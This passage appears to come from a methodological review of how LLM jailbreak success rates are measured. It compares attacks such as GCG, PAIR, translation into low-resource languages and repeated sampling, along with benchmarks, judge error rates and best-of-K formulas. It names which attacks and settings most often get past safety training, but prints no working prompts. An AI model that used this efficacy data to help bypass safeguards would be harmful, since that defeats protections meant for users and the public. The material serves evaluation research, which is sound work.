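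The averages also hide large differences between models. Across 16 attacks, the mean success rate on GPT-5.2 was 4.7%, but GPTFUZZER succeeded 41.8% of the time. CodeChameleon succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 68% on Claude Sonnet 4, whose mean success rate was only 11.0%. A newer model can resist most published attacks and still be quite vulnerable to one.

GCG's results vary even more. Chu and colleagues ran it for 500 steps and reported a 48% success rate on Llama 3.1. That is far above GCG's average in *SoK*, probably because *SoK* ran a very small search.

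Transfer attacks with GCG seem to have become less effective on GPT-4. Mehrotra's team found that none of 50 prompts that GCG had built on Vicuna worked on a later version of GPT-4, and Chao's team reported a success rate of 4%. The results for GPT-3.5 are less clear, because Mehrotra's team reported 8% and Chao's team 57%. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that developers may have updated their models to resist GCG. But Chao's team got its higher rate on the newer version of GPT-3.5, so updates can't be the whole explanation.

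### Why the families are hard to rank

Before researchers can rank families of attacks, they have to decide which family each attack belongs to. Chu and colleagues give every attack one category, based on how it produces its prompts. They class GCG as "feedback-based", along with PAIR and TAP, because they count a gradient as a kind of feedback. They class AutoDAN as "heuristic-based", along with GPTFUZZER and LAA, although it also relies on feedback and uses the same loss as GCG. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* instead uses three groups, which are attacks driven by a helper model, encodings and gradient-based attacks, so GCG and PAIR are in separate groups.

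*SoK* lets an attack have several labels. TAP counts as both heuristic search and collaboration between models, and GPTFUZZER as both heuristic search and generation by a language model. Another 2026 survey, by Xu and colleagues, classifies each attack that spans several categories by its dominant mechanism. Multiple labels describe hybrid attacks better, but single labels make it easier to calculate an average for each family without counting an attack twice. When *SoK* compares families, it also puts each attack in a single group, with GPTFUZZER, PAIR and TAP under helper-model search.

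Each of the main groups has only five attacks, so one strong attack can decide how the groups rank. *SoK* tested this by removing attacks one at a time. On closed models, prompt transformation appeared to lead by 2.3 percentage points, but it trailed by 1.7 points without CodeChameleon. On open models, helper-model search led by 3.9 points, but it trailed by 2.0 points without GPTFUZZER.

These leads appear to refer to success rates with defences in place, measured against the next-best family. Averaging the study's published rates for individual attacks gives nearly the same result:

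| Family | Models | Mean of all five attacks (%) | Mean without the strongest (%) | Next-best family (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt transformation | Closed | 14.0 | 10.0 | Helper-model search, 11.8 |
| Helper-model search | Open | 23.9 | 18.1 | Splitting or concealing the request, 20.1 |

Prompt transformation and helper-model search also lose their leads when there are no defences. Prompt transformation's success rate drops from 31.2% to 24.9% on the closed models, below the 26.4% for attacks that split or conceal the request. Helper-model search drops from 40.5% to 29.5% on the open models and falls from first to third among the three large families.

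Attacks that transform, split or conceal a request were more likely to turn a harmful answer into a harmless one on the open models than on the closed ones, and this held whichever attack the team left out. It seems safer to conclude that smaller models have trouble following complicated prompts than that any one family is the strongest.

Even two individual attacks on one model can be hard to rank. Several teams have published results for PAIR and GCG on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2:

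| Test | PAIR (%) | GCG (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues, JailbreakBench requests | 4 | 2 |
| Chao and colleagues, AdvBench requests | 10 | 54 |
| Chu and colleagues | 48 | 56 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, refusal phrases | 88 | 34 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, language-model judge | 8 | 18 |

PAIR has the higher success rate in two of the table's five rows, and GCG in the other three. The last two rows come from the same experiment, scored by different judges. The teams also used different requests and allowed different numbers of attempts. The table omits the GCG figure from Mehrotra's team because they copied it from Chao's paper, so the 54% in both papers is not independent confirmation.

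Defences can also change which attacks succeed most often. In tests by Chu and colleagues, LAA succeeded 88% of the time on Llama 2, compared with 48% for PAIR. But a filter called PromptGuard can cut LAA's success rate to zero, because LAA's prompts start from a fixed template and look much alike. PAIR and TAP write more varied prompts, and both still succeeded more than 15% of the time with all eight of the study's defences in place.

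## What counts as a success: the test requests and the judge

In those five tests, PAIR's success rate on Llama 2 ranged from 4% to 88%. Part of that spread comes from which requests the researchers tested and how they decided whether a response was a success, two choices that have little to do with the attack.

### The main collections of test requests

Zou's team published AdvBench in 2023 along with GCG. A language model wrote its 520 short instructions, on subjects such as hacking, fraud and weapons, and many of them are nearly the same. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) counts 24 that ask how to make a bomb, so an attack that worked only on those would have a success rate of almost 5%. According to *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Chao's team later picked out 50 requests to reduce the repetition. Nguyen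 and colleagues used the same 50 and printed the list, which still has three requests about breaking into government databases and three about homemade explosives.

HarmBench, from 2024, has 400 requests in its test set and sorts them by subject and type. Its developers also trained a classifier to judge the responses. JailbreakBench, also from 2024, standardises more of the experiment. It distinguishes white-box, black-box and transfer attacks, compares several judges and keeps a public leaderboard.

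Souly and colleagues created StrongREJECT because they found faults in the older collections. Some requests could not be answered. One asks whether the user's symptoms mean cancer but lists no symptoms, and one asks for classified information about nuclear weapons, which is hopefully not in a model's training data. GPT-4 readily answered another request, about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places.

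StrongREJECT has 313 requests in six categories, such as violence, disinformation and non-violent crime. About 70% are new. It includes a request only if the leading models of the time refused it and a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. The one-hour rule makes responses easy to check and safe to publish, but it also means that a successful attack gives the attacker only what an hour of searching would have found.

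### Requests that models answer without an attack

Chu's team wrote 160 questions, ten for each of 16 uses that AI companies forbid. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many of these questions "succeeded" with no attack. The success rate without an attack ranged from 31% on Llama 2 to 52% on Vicuna, and it could reach 80% to 94% in categories such as adult content.

Rates this high could mean that the models are unsafe or that the questions are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the questions were harmless, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They also checked the ten questions about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. Answering would clearly break the policy for only one, which Llama 3 refused to answer. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

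Much of the problem is how the questions are worded. Several ask whether the model *can* do something forbidden but leave out the details it would need. When asked whether it could generate campaign materials for various demographic groups, Llama 3 took the question to be about marketing, said that it could, and asked for more information. A judge that looks only for refusals would count this reply as a success.

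Chu's team reported that attacks in the political category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conclusion misleading, and they seem right, since most of the questions don't clearly test the ban. They also object to comparing categories in a set like this, because nobody has checked that the questions in each category are equally hard to get answered.

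A high clean success rate doesn't always come from harmless requests, though. In *SoK*, the same 100 requests had a clean success rate of 0% on GPT-5.2 and 55.2% on Ministral-8B, so the difference must come from the models or the judge.

One way to allow for the clean success rate is to count only the requests that get a harmful answer with the attack but not without it. By this count, the ten-point gap between the open and closed models in *SoK* shrinks to 0.8 points. The black-box attacks turned a safe answer into a harmful one for 21.2% of requests on the open models and 20.4% on the closed ones. Nearly all of the original gap came from requests that the open models would have answered without the attack.

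### Three kinds of automatic judge

People can judge responses well, but human labelling is slow and expensive. Souly and colleagues spent their whole labelling budget of $2,500 on 1,361 responses, each rated by five people. The main experiment in *SoK* produced 166,200 responses. Most large studies therefore use one of three kinds of automatic judge.

The simplest judge looks for refusal phrases from a list, such as "I cannot help with that", and counts a response as a success if it contains none of them. This method doesn't check whether the response answers the request, so gibberish counts as a success. It can also miss a harmful answer that opens with a warning or an apology.

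A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to separate harmful responses from harmless ones. HarmBench's classifier and Meta's Llama Guard are common choices. Researchers can run them on their own computers, so the judge stays the same from one study to the next. But a classifier may do badly on responses unlike its training examples.

The third option is to give a general-purpose language model the response, usually the request too, and a rubric (written marking instructions). The verdict depends on the model as well as the rubric, and a company may change the model without notice. The model may also refuse to mark harmful text. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a comparison of six judges, uses an uncensored model for this reason.

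### The StrongREJECT score

StrongREJECT comes with its own rubric. The judge decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the formula is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. On the original 1-to-5 ratings, this is the same as

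score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2) / 8

A response that isn't a refusal and is rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 5/8, or 0.625. A vague, unconvincing response rated 1 for both scores zero, the same as a refusal. Under the rubric, a response also counts as a refusal if nothing in it is relevant to the original request.

Researchers need a cut-off to turn these scores into a success rate. Nguyen and colleagues count scores above 0.5 as successes. A response rated 3 and 2 scores 0.375, so it fails under their cut-off but would succeed under a cut-off of 0.25. Two teams that use the same rubric with different cut-offs can therefore report different success rates.

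Souly and colleagues tested the judges by comparing their scores with human ratings of responses to 17 jailbreaks. The table shows some of the results, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Judge | Kind | Average difference from human score | Agreement with human ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | Word list | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge | Language model with rubric | +0.208 | 0.157 |
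| PAIR's judge | Language model with rubric | +0.152 | 0.249 |
| HarmBench | Trained classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | Trained classifier | −0.023 | 0.900 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | Language model with rubric | +0.012 | 0.846 |

In the last column, 1 means that the judge ranked the jailbreaks in the same order as people did, and −1 means the reverse order. The word list has a negative figure, so the jailbreaks it ranked highest tended to be ones that people ranked low. Souly and colleagues suggest this is because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so they often produce responses that neither refuse nor help.

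StrongREJECT had some advantage in this test because its developers chose the requests from their own collection and designed the rubric to measure what they wanted the human ratings to capture. But HarmBench's classifier, from another team, also did well.

### One experiment with three judges

In 2023 Yong and colleagues reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time on GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, they found that the responses were mostly empty or incoherent.

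In their October 2026 experiment, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks, including a similar one, on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3-8B. They used the 50 AdvBench requests on each model, which gives 150 cases per attack. They scored the results with a refusal word list, a trained classifier and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT rubric. The table averages their published rates over the three models.

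| Attack | Word list (%) | Classifier (%) | Rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| AutoDAN | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Examples of harmful answers | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
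| No attack | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

The translation attack put each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translated the responses back into English. It ranked first by word list and by classifier but last by rubric, with four successes in 150 cases. The researchers read the 50 final responses that a scoring model had selected from Vicuna and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, apparently because Vicuna took translation to be the task. These responses contain no refusal phrases, so the word list counts them as successes.

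Which judge is stricter depends on the attack. The classifier counted no successes for DeepInception, while the rubric counted 56. For the translation attack, the classifier counted far more successes than the rubric. The word list didn't always give the highest success rate either. On Vicuna, persuasive prompts succeeded 92% of the time by word list and 100% by rubric, so some responses probably contained a refusal phrase but went on to help.

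The 31 translated requests show that the word list misjudged many responses, but they don't show that the rubric judged the rest correctly. Nobody systematically checked Qwen3-30B's verdicts against human labels, and the same model helped run two of the attacks, PAIR and persuasive prompts. The three judges also handled multiple responses differently. The word list counted a request as a success if any response passed, and the rubric used the highest score, but the classifier received only one response, chosen by another model. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from how each procedure selected responses rather than how it judged them.

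### How judge errors change the success rate

Three rates determine how much a judge's errors change the measured success rate. The true success rate, *a*, is the share of responses that a perfect judge would count as harmful. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the real judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it counts as successes.

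The harmful responses add TPR × *a* to the reported rate, and the others add FPR × (1 − *a*). So, on average,

expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can make two equally vulnerable models look different. In their example, both models have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The table shows the example with 100 responses per model.

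| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful responses | 50 | 50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Harmful responses counted as successes | 38 | 45 |
| Other responses counted as successes | 8 | 15 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge accounts for the whole 14-point difference that makes Model B look more vulnerable. The judge's overall accuracy is 80% in both cases, so reporting it wouldn't reveal the problem.

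Real judges do make more errors on some models than on others. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the developers of the LAA attack noticed that Claude 2.1 gave a particular kind of safe response that both of their judges often misclassified as harmful. In one case in the LAA paper, the choice of judge also changes which of two models has the higher attack success rate. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a GPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

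The choice of judge can change whether a defence seems to work. *SoK* tested RPO, a defence that adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt. RPO raised the success rate of attacks by 3.2 points according to the main judge, but lowered it by 2.0 points when success was judged by refusal phrases.

### Correcting for judge errors

If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

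*a* = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for model A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for model B, so the false difference disappears.

The correction fails if TPR and FPR are equal, because the judge's verdicts then carry no information and the formula divides by zero. It is unreliable if they are close. With a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.50, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of ten points in the estimate.

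A more common problem is using error rates that don't fit the model or attack. Suppose researchers measured the judge on a mixture of responses from models A and B and found an average TPR of 0.83 and FPR of 0.23. If they used these figures for both models, they would estimate true rates of 38% for A and 62% for B, widening the false gap from 14 points to 23. The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer, such as a negative rate, that clearly signals a problem, but both estimates here look plausible.

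The formula also assumes that the judge sees one response per request. When an attack gets many tries, the judge has many chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of only 1% would count about 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 tries each, even if every response were harmless. This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent.

### Error rates measured in 2026

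Judges can miss real successes as well as count failed attacks as successes. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), experts in attacking models labelled 600 jailbreak attempts by hand and compared their labels with the verdicts of a system of three automatic judges. The system had a false positive rate of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. At these error rates, a reported success rate of 40% would correspond to a true rate of about 51%.

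The judge's errors also varied by subject. It missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity. If the true success rate were 50% in both, the judge would report roughly 34% for biology and 45% for cybersecurity. That gap would arise because the judge is worse at recognising harmful answers about biology, but a reader might conclude that the model is harder to jailbreak on that subject. The labellers weren't specialists in these subjects, so their labels may also contain mistakes.

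*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by Schwinn and colleagues, seems to show the opposite. The team collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models under five attacks, one of which was simply repeating the plain request. They found that four well-known judges, including HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, were on average only slightly better than chance, and that false positives accounted for part of many attacks' success.

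This result applies only to responses that StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge had already marked as harmful, because having people label every failed attempt would have cost too much. Plain refusals, which are easy to judge, were therefore mostly missing. The paper reports that people labelled 1,437 responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, although it prints the two percentages the wrong way round. By those counts, people agreed with the judge on only 22% of these responses, even though it had agreed well with human rankings in its developers' own test.

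When real successes are rare, a large share of the successes a judge counts can be false even if its false positive rate is low. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request in this study. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful and that the judge has the error rates from *AI Security Leaderboard*. It would correctly mark about 76 responses as harmful, but with a false positive rate of 2.3%, it would also mark about 228 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Three-quarters of the successes it counted would be false.

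Schwinn and colleagues correct their success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of responses marked harmful that truly are. This removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful responses the judge missed. The correction works better for a judge that overcounts harmful responses than for one that mostly undercounts them, like the *AI Security Leaderboard* system.

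Human labels also depend on how "harmful" is defined. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model at least partly complied, even if its instructions wouldn't work. StrongREJECT measures how useful the answer appears to be. A confident but useless answer could therefore count as a success by the first standard and score low by the second.

People also agree more about the verdict than about the reasons for it. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses. Their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 for whether the response legitimised harm and 0.63 for whether it enabled harm. A single reviewer then labelled each of the remaining responses in the set of 859.

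Even with human labels, the best judge isn't always clear. In *MultiBreak* (2026), Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT judge had a much lower false positive rate but agreed less with people overall. Researchers might prefer the GPT judge if they mainly want to avoid inflated success rates, or Llama Guard if they mainly want to catch every failure. PAIR's headline rates come from a version of Llama Guard, so false positives may have inflated them.

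The success rate can also be unclear when two automatic judges give similar totals. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge 3,150 responses in ten languages, and their overall totals were similar. But in Swahili, GPT-4o marked 129 responses as unsafe, 88 as safe and 94 as invalid. The success rate is 41% if the denominator includes the invalid responses and 59% if it doesn't. Similar totals also don't prove that the judges agreed about individual responses, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out.

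### What the judge knows about the request

A judge's verdict can also depend on how the researchers describe the request to it. HarmBench's classifier takes the response and a description of the harmful behaviour. After a jailbreak, that description could be the original request or the full text that the attack sent to the model.

*SoK* tests both on the saved responses from its comparison of four helper models for ABJ, the attack that recasts a request as an analysis task. The researchers didn't query the target again, so only the judging changes within each row.

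| Helper model | HarmBench, given the attack text (%) | HarmBench, given the original request (%) | GPT-4.1 mini, given only the response (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.8 | 6.2 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0 | 10.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0 | 3.0 | 27.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 89.0 | 18.0 | 61.0 |

Changing the description moved the success rate by 71 to 87 points and changed which helper looked best. Vicuna-13B came first in two of the columns, but third when the classifier saw the attack text.

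There are two likely explanations. The attack text is full of harmful material, which may lead the classifier to mark almost any response as harmful. When given the original request instead, the classifier may miss harmful responses because they answer the disguised version of the task. For every helper, GPT-4.1 mini judged between a quarter and a half of the responses to be harmful when HarmBench, given the original request, did not.

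The original request is the better choice in principle, because an attack succeeds only if it gets the attacker what they wanted, but the 3% to 18% in that column may still be wrong. Without the request, GPT-4.1 mini can detect harmful content but can't tell whether it is what the attacker asked for. The study has no human labels to show which column is most accurate, and this comparison covers only one attack on one target.

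### Judges with random verdicts

A language model used as a judge may also give different verdicts on the same response. This should rarely happen at a temperature of zero, but at higher temperatures a borderline response may pass one time and fail the next.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (May 2026) measured this effect with four attacks, five open models and two versions of Llama Guard as judges. They counted a jailbreak as a success only if the judge rated it harmful every time they asked. When they raised the number of verdicts from one to ten, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. For example, PAIR's rate fell from 96% to 80%.

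The largest change came from the judge's temperature. When ten harmful verdicts were required, Crescendo succeeded 86% of the time with the judge at a temperature of zero and 32% at 1.0. At zero, asking ten times made no difference because the judge repeated its first verdict. According to the paper's introduction, a higher judge temperature inflates the success rate based on a single verdict, but here it lowered the rate when ten were required.

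Requiring all ten verdicts to be "harmful" is a strict test. If a judge marks a response as harmful with probability *q* each time, independently, the response passes with probability *q*¹⁰, which is only about 35% for *q* = 0.9. The rule therefore removes many responses that the judge would nearly always call harmful, as well as those it would call harmful only occasionally. A judge at a temperature of zero avoids this problem, but it can still make the same mistake every time.

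The size of these effects is uncertain because the test set was small. Monteuuis and colleagues describe it as ten prompts, each attacked with five random seeds, which would make 86% and 32% equal to 43 and 16 successes out of 50. However, an appendix calculates confidence intervals from 1,000 prompts, which doesn't match that description. One or two odd verdicts couldn't explain a drop from 43 successes to 16, but ten prompts are too few to show how much judge temperature would matter across a full set of requests.

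## How attempts and settings change the success rate

The success rate depends on how many responses the judge evaluates, even if the judge never makes mistakes. An attacker who asks 90 times has 90 chances of getting a harmful answer, and many papers count the request as a success if any one attempt works.

### One attempt or the best of many

The basic success rate formula, (*J*₁ + *J*₂ + … + *J*ₙ) / *n*, gives the one-attempt rate because each request gets a single judged response.

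The best-of-*K* rate gives each request up to *K* responses and counts the request if the judge accepts at least one of them:

best-of-*K* rate = (*B*₁ + *B*₂ + … + *B*ₙ) / *n*

Here *B*₁ is 1 if any response to the first request succeeds and 0 otherwise. Both formulas divide by the number of requests, so a test with 50 requests and 100 responses to each still gives a rate out of 50. Papers call both "attack success rate".

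To see how far apart the two can be, take one request and suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

| Attempts | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
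| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 90 | 9% | 60% | 99% |
| 392 | 32% | 98% | almost 100% |

PAIR allows up to 90 queries per request. With that many tries, an attack that works 1% of the time would succeed on about 60% of requests, even though each try would be no more likely to work.

### Why the simple formula fails

The formula applies to a single request. Using it with the average probability for a test set overestimates the success rate over repeated attempts unless all requests are equally difficult. Suppose that 100 requests have an average success probability of 1% per attempt. If every request has a probability of 1%, about 60 will succeed within 90 attempts each. But if ten requests have a probability of 10% and the other 90 can't succeed at all, only about ten will.

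Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data from the Best-of-N attack on 159 HarmBench requests. On each request, the chance of continued failure shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all requests improved much more slowly, roughly following

−log(best-of-*K* rate) ≈ *a* × *K*⁻ᵇ

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model. The easy requests give way early, and after that the average depends on a small group of very hard ones. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every request eventually succeeded against it within the number of attempts allowed, so it had no such group, and its rate rose faster than this curve.

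Researchers who can't run 1,000 attempts per request could predict the result by estimating each request's probability of success from 100 attempts, putting it into the formula with *K* = 1,000 and averaging the results. This allows for differences in difficulty between requests, but it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible. If that request's true probability is 0.2% per attempt, it has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

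Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured how much this matters. They tested three attacks on two models with two judges, and the predictions for 1,000 attempts were wrong by 12.0 percentage points on average. Their own method fits a smooth distribution (a beta distribution) to the requests' success probabilities, which allows for requests that are very hard but not impossible. It then extrapolates from the measured rate:

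rate at *N* attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at *n* attempts) × (*n*/*N*)ᵅ

The exponent *α* comes from the fitted distribution. If an attack reaches 60% after 100 attempts and *α* is 0.3, the predicted success rate after 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1⁰·³, or about 80%. The method's average error was 1.7 points. The fitted values apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and requests, so a team that changes any of these has to measure again.

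Which of two attacks succeeds more often can also depend on the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1 mini, Feng and colleagues compared ADV-LLM, a model trained to write suffixes, with random changes to the letters of a request. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate after one attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had reached 92.6% and ADV-LLM 75.2%. Judge error may have inflated both figures, since the judge could wrongly accept a harmless response on any of up to 1,000 attempts per request.

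The formula also fails for adaptive attacks. PAIR's second prompt depends on the target's reply to its first, so the attempts aren't independent and the chance of success can change from one to the next. Researchers have to measure the success rate of such an attack at each number of attempts.

### Attempts that are not really different

Repeating an attack helps only if something changes between attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this variation must come from random changes to the prompt by the attack or random responses from the target or its defence. In one of its tests, the encoding produced the same text every time and the target ran at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, so the hundred attempts differed only because of small irregularities in how the server processed requests in batches.

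The paper recommends counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. The median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in its main tests, so nearly every response was new. With 100 attempts, a ratio near 0.01 would mean that the "best of 100" was effectively one attempt.

If a team saves all its responses, it can work out the rate for any smaller number of attempts without running the attack again. With *M* saved responses to a request, *k* of them successful, the chance that a random selection of *K* contains at least one success is

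1 − C(*M* − *k*, *K*) / C(*M*, *K*)

where C(*M*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* responses from *M*. With 100 saved responses and two successes, ten attempts would succeed 19% of the time. The average wait for the first success is (*M* + 1)/(*k* + 1), or about 34 attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports the median of this wait, but only over requests with at least one success. The median can therefore look low even when most requests never gave way.

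### Generation Exploitation and GCG

In 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the target's decoding settings. They reported a success rate of 89% on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, compared with 31% for GCG.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined how the team had calculated the two figures. Generation Exploitation took eight responses from each of 49 decoding settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking response, and the judge assessed that one. GCG ran 500 steps of search for a suffix, then took one response from the target using the final suffix.

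The 89% is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while the 31% is a one-attempt rate. With 392 attempts, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such rates to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for patients on a new drug and three-year survival for those on the old one.

One defence of the original comparison is that GCG's single response comes after a long search, so generating 392 ordinary responses may well take less computing time. An attacker who cares only about computing time might reasonably prefer Generation Exploitation, but the success rates of 89% and 31% don't measure that. A closer comparison would also give GCG 392 chances, for example by judging a response to 392 of the 500 suffixes it passes through during the search. Without that test, nobody can tell from these figures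 which attack is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether the decoding settings themselves raised the success rate. They used the same 100 requests, took 49 responses from each setting, and calculated a one-attempt rate and a best-of-49 rate for each. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the one-attempt rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature.

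An extreme example shows how this can happen:

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability of each request | 20 requests at 100%, 80 at 0% | All 100 requests at 20% |
| One-attempt rate | 20% | 20% |
| Best-of-49 rate | 20% | Almost 100% |

The actual change was smaller but in the same direction. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-attempt rate, but over 49 attempts the small chances added up. The result is less clear on the smaller 7-billion-parameter version, where the one-attempt rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

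### Repeating the plain request

If repetition alone can raise the success rate this much, studies should compare a jailbreak given 50 attempts with a plain request also given 50. Many instead compare the jailbreak's best-of-*K* rate with the plain request's success rate on one attempt. Chu's team, for example, gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts and the plain request one.

Chouldechova and colleagues ran the missing baseline on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, sending each of Chu's 160 questions 50 times, unchanged, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the questions, compared with the 31% Chu's team reported for a single attempt. The best jailbreak in Chu's study, LAA, reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others were below 60%.

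Different judges scored the two results, so the five-point gap between 83% and 88% means little. The result casts doubt on how much most of those jailbreaks added to simple persistence. But many of the questions were harmless or borderline, which made them unusually easy, so the result doesn't show that Llama 2 would help with 83% of seriously harmful requests.

The hundred-repetition test by Nguyen and colleagues used more clearly harmful requests and a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. The result depended heavily on the judge:

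| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Refusal word list | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model with the StrongREJECT rubric | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | About 42% |

If the judge independently mistook just 0.7% of harmless responses for successes, those errors alone could produce the rubric's 50% over a hundred attempts. They are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the researcher's hand reading mostly matched the rubric's results on which cases were real successes. However, the researcher had no written criteria, so the 42% is a rough figure.

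The same team also varied the number of attempts for two attacks on Vicuna: DeepInception and a rewriting attack in which the target model rephrases the request.

| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 32%, with one response | 64%, with five searches and up to 25 responses |
| Revised test | 66%, with five responses | 16%, with one search and up to five responses |

Rewriting led by 32 points in the first test and trailed by 50 in the second. The second comparison is fairer in one respect, because both attacks could get up to five responses from the target. But rewriting also had only one starting point instead of five, and each revision depends on the one before, so a search that starts badly may never succeed. The experiment can't separate the effect of fewer responses from the effect of fewer searches. Even with equal numbers of responses, the two attacks take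 different amounts of work, because rewriting also calls a model to rephrase each prompt and check for refusals.

If every request in the DeepInception test had a 32% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would succeed 1 − 0.68⁵ = 85% of the time. The measured rate was 66%, probably because here too some requests remained hard however often the team repeated them.

### The attack's own settings

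Most attacks have settings that the attacker must choose, such as the instructions for a helper model or the number of rounds. Papers often try several combinations and put the best result in the abstract. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, published in May 2026, Carsten Maple, Abhishek Kumar and Riya Tapwal propose two further measures. The first, the variant sensitivity measure, shows how far the best setting is above the average one:

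variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

The first measure is 0 if all settings do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. The second measure, union coverage, is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded.

Suppose that one setting succeeds on requests 1 to 6 out of ten and another on requests 5 to 9. The best rate is 60%, the mean is 55% and the union is 90%. The best rate is the highest success rate of any single setting, whereas the union counts every request on which at least one setting succeeds. Authors don't always make clear which they mean. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the GPTFUZZER paper uses "Top-1" for the single prompt template that does best over all requests, while Chu's team uses the same term when each request can have a different successful attempt.

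Maple and colleagues tested PAIR on Mistral-7B with 100 HarmBench requests. They used the three sets of instructions that PAIR's developers published for the helper model, and allowed one, two or three rounds.

| Instructions to the helper | One round (%) | Two rounds (%) | Three rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 19 | 42 | 53 |
| Logical appeal | 17 | 31 | 55 |
| Appeal to authority | 24 | 47 | 69 |
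| Any of the three | 48 | 75 | 88 |

The best of the nine settings had a success rate of 69%, and the mean across all nine was 39.7%. The variant sensitivity is therefore (69 − 39.7)/69 = 0.425, and the union coverage is 88%.

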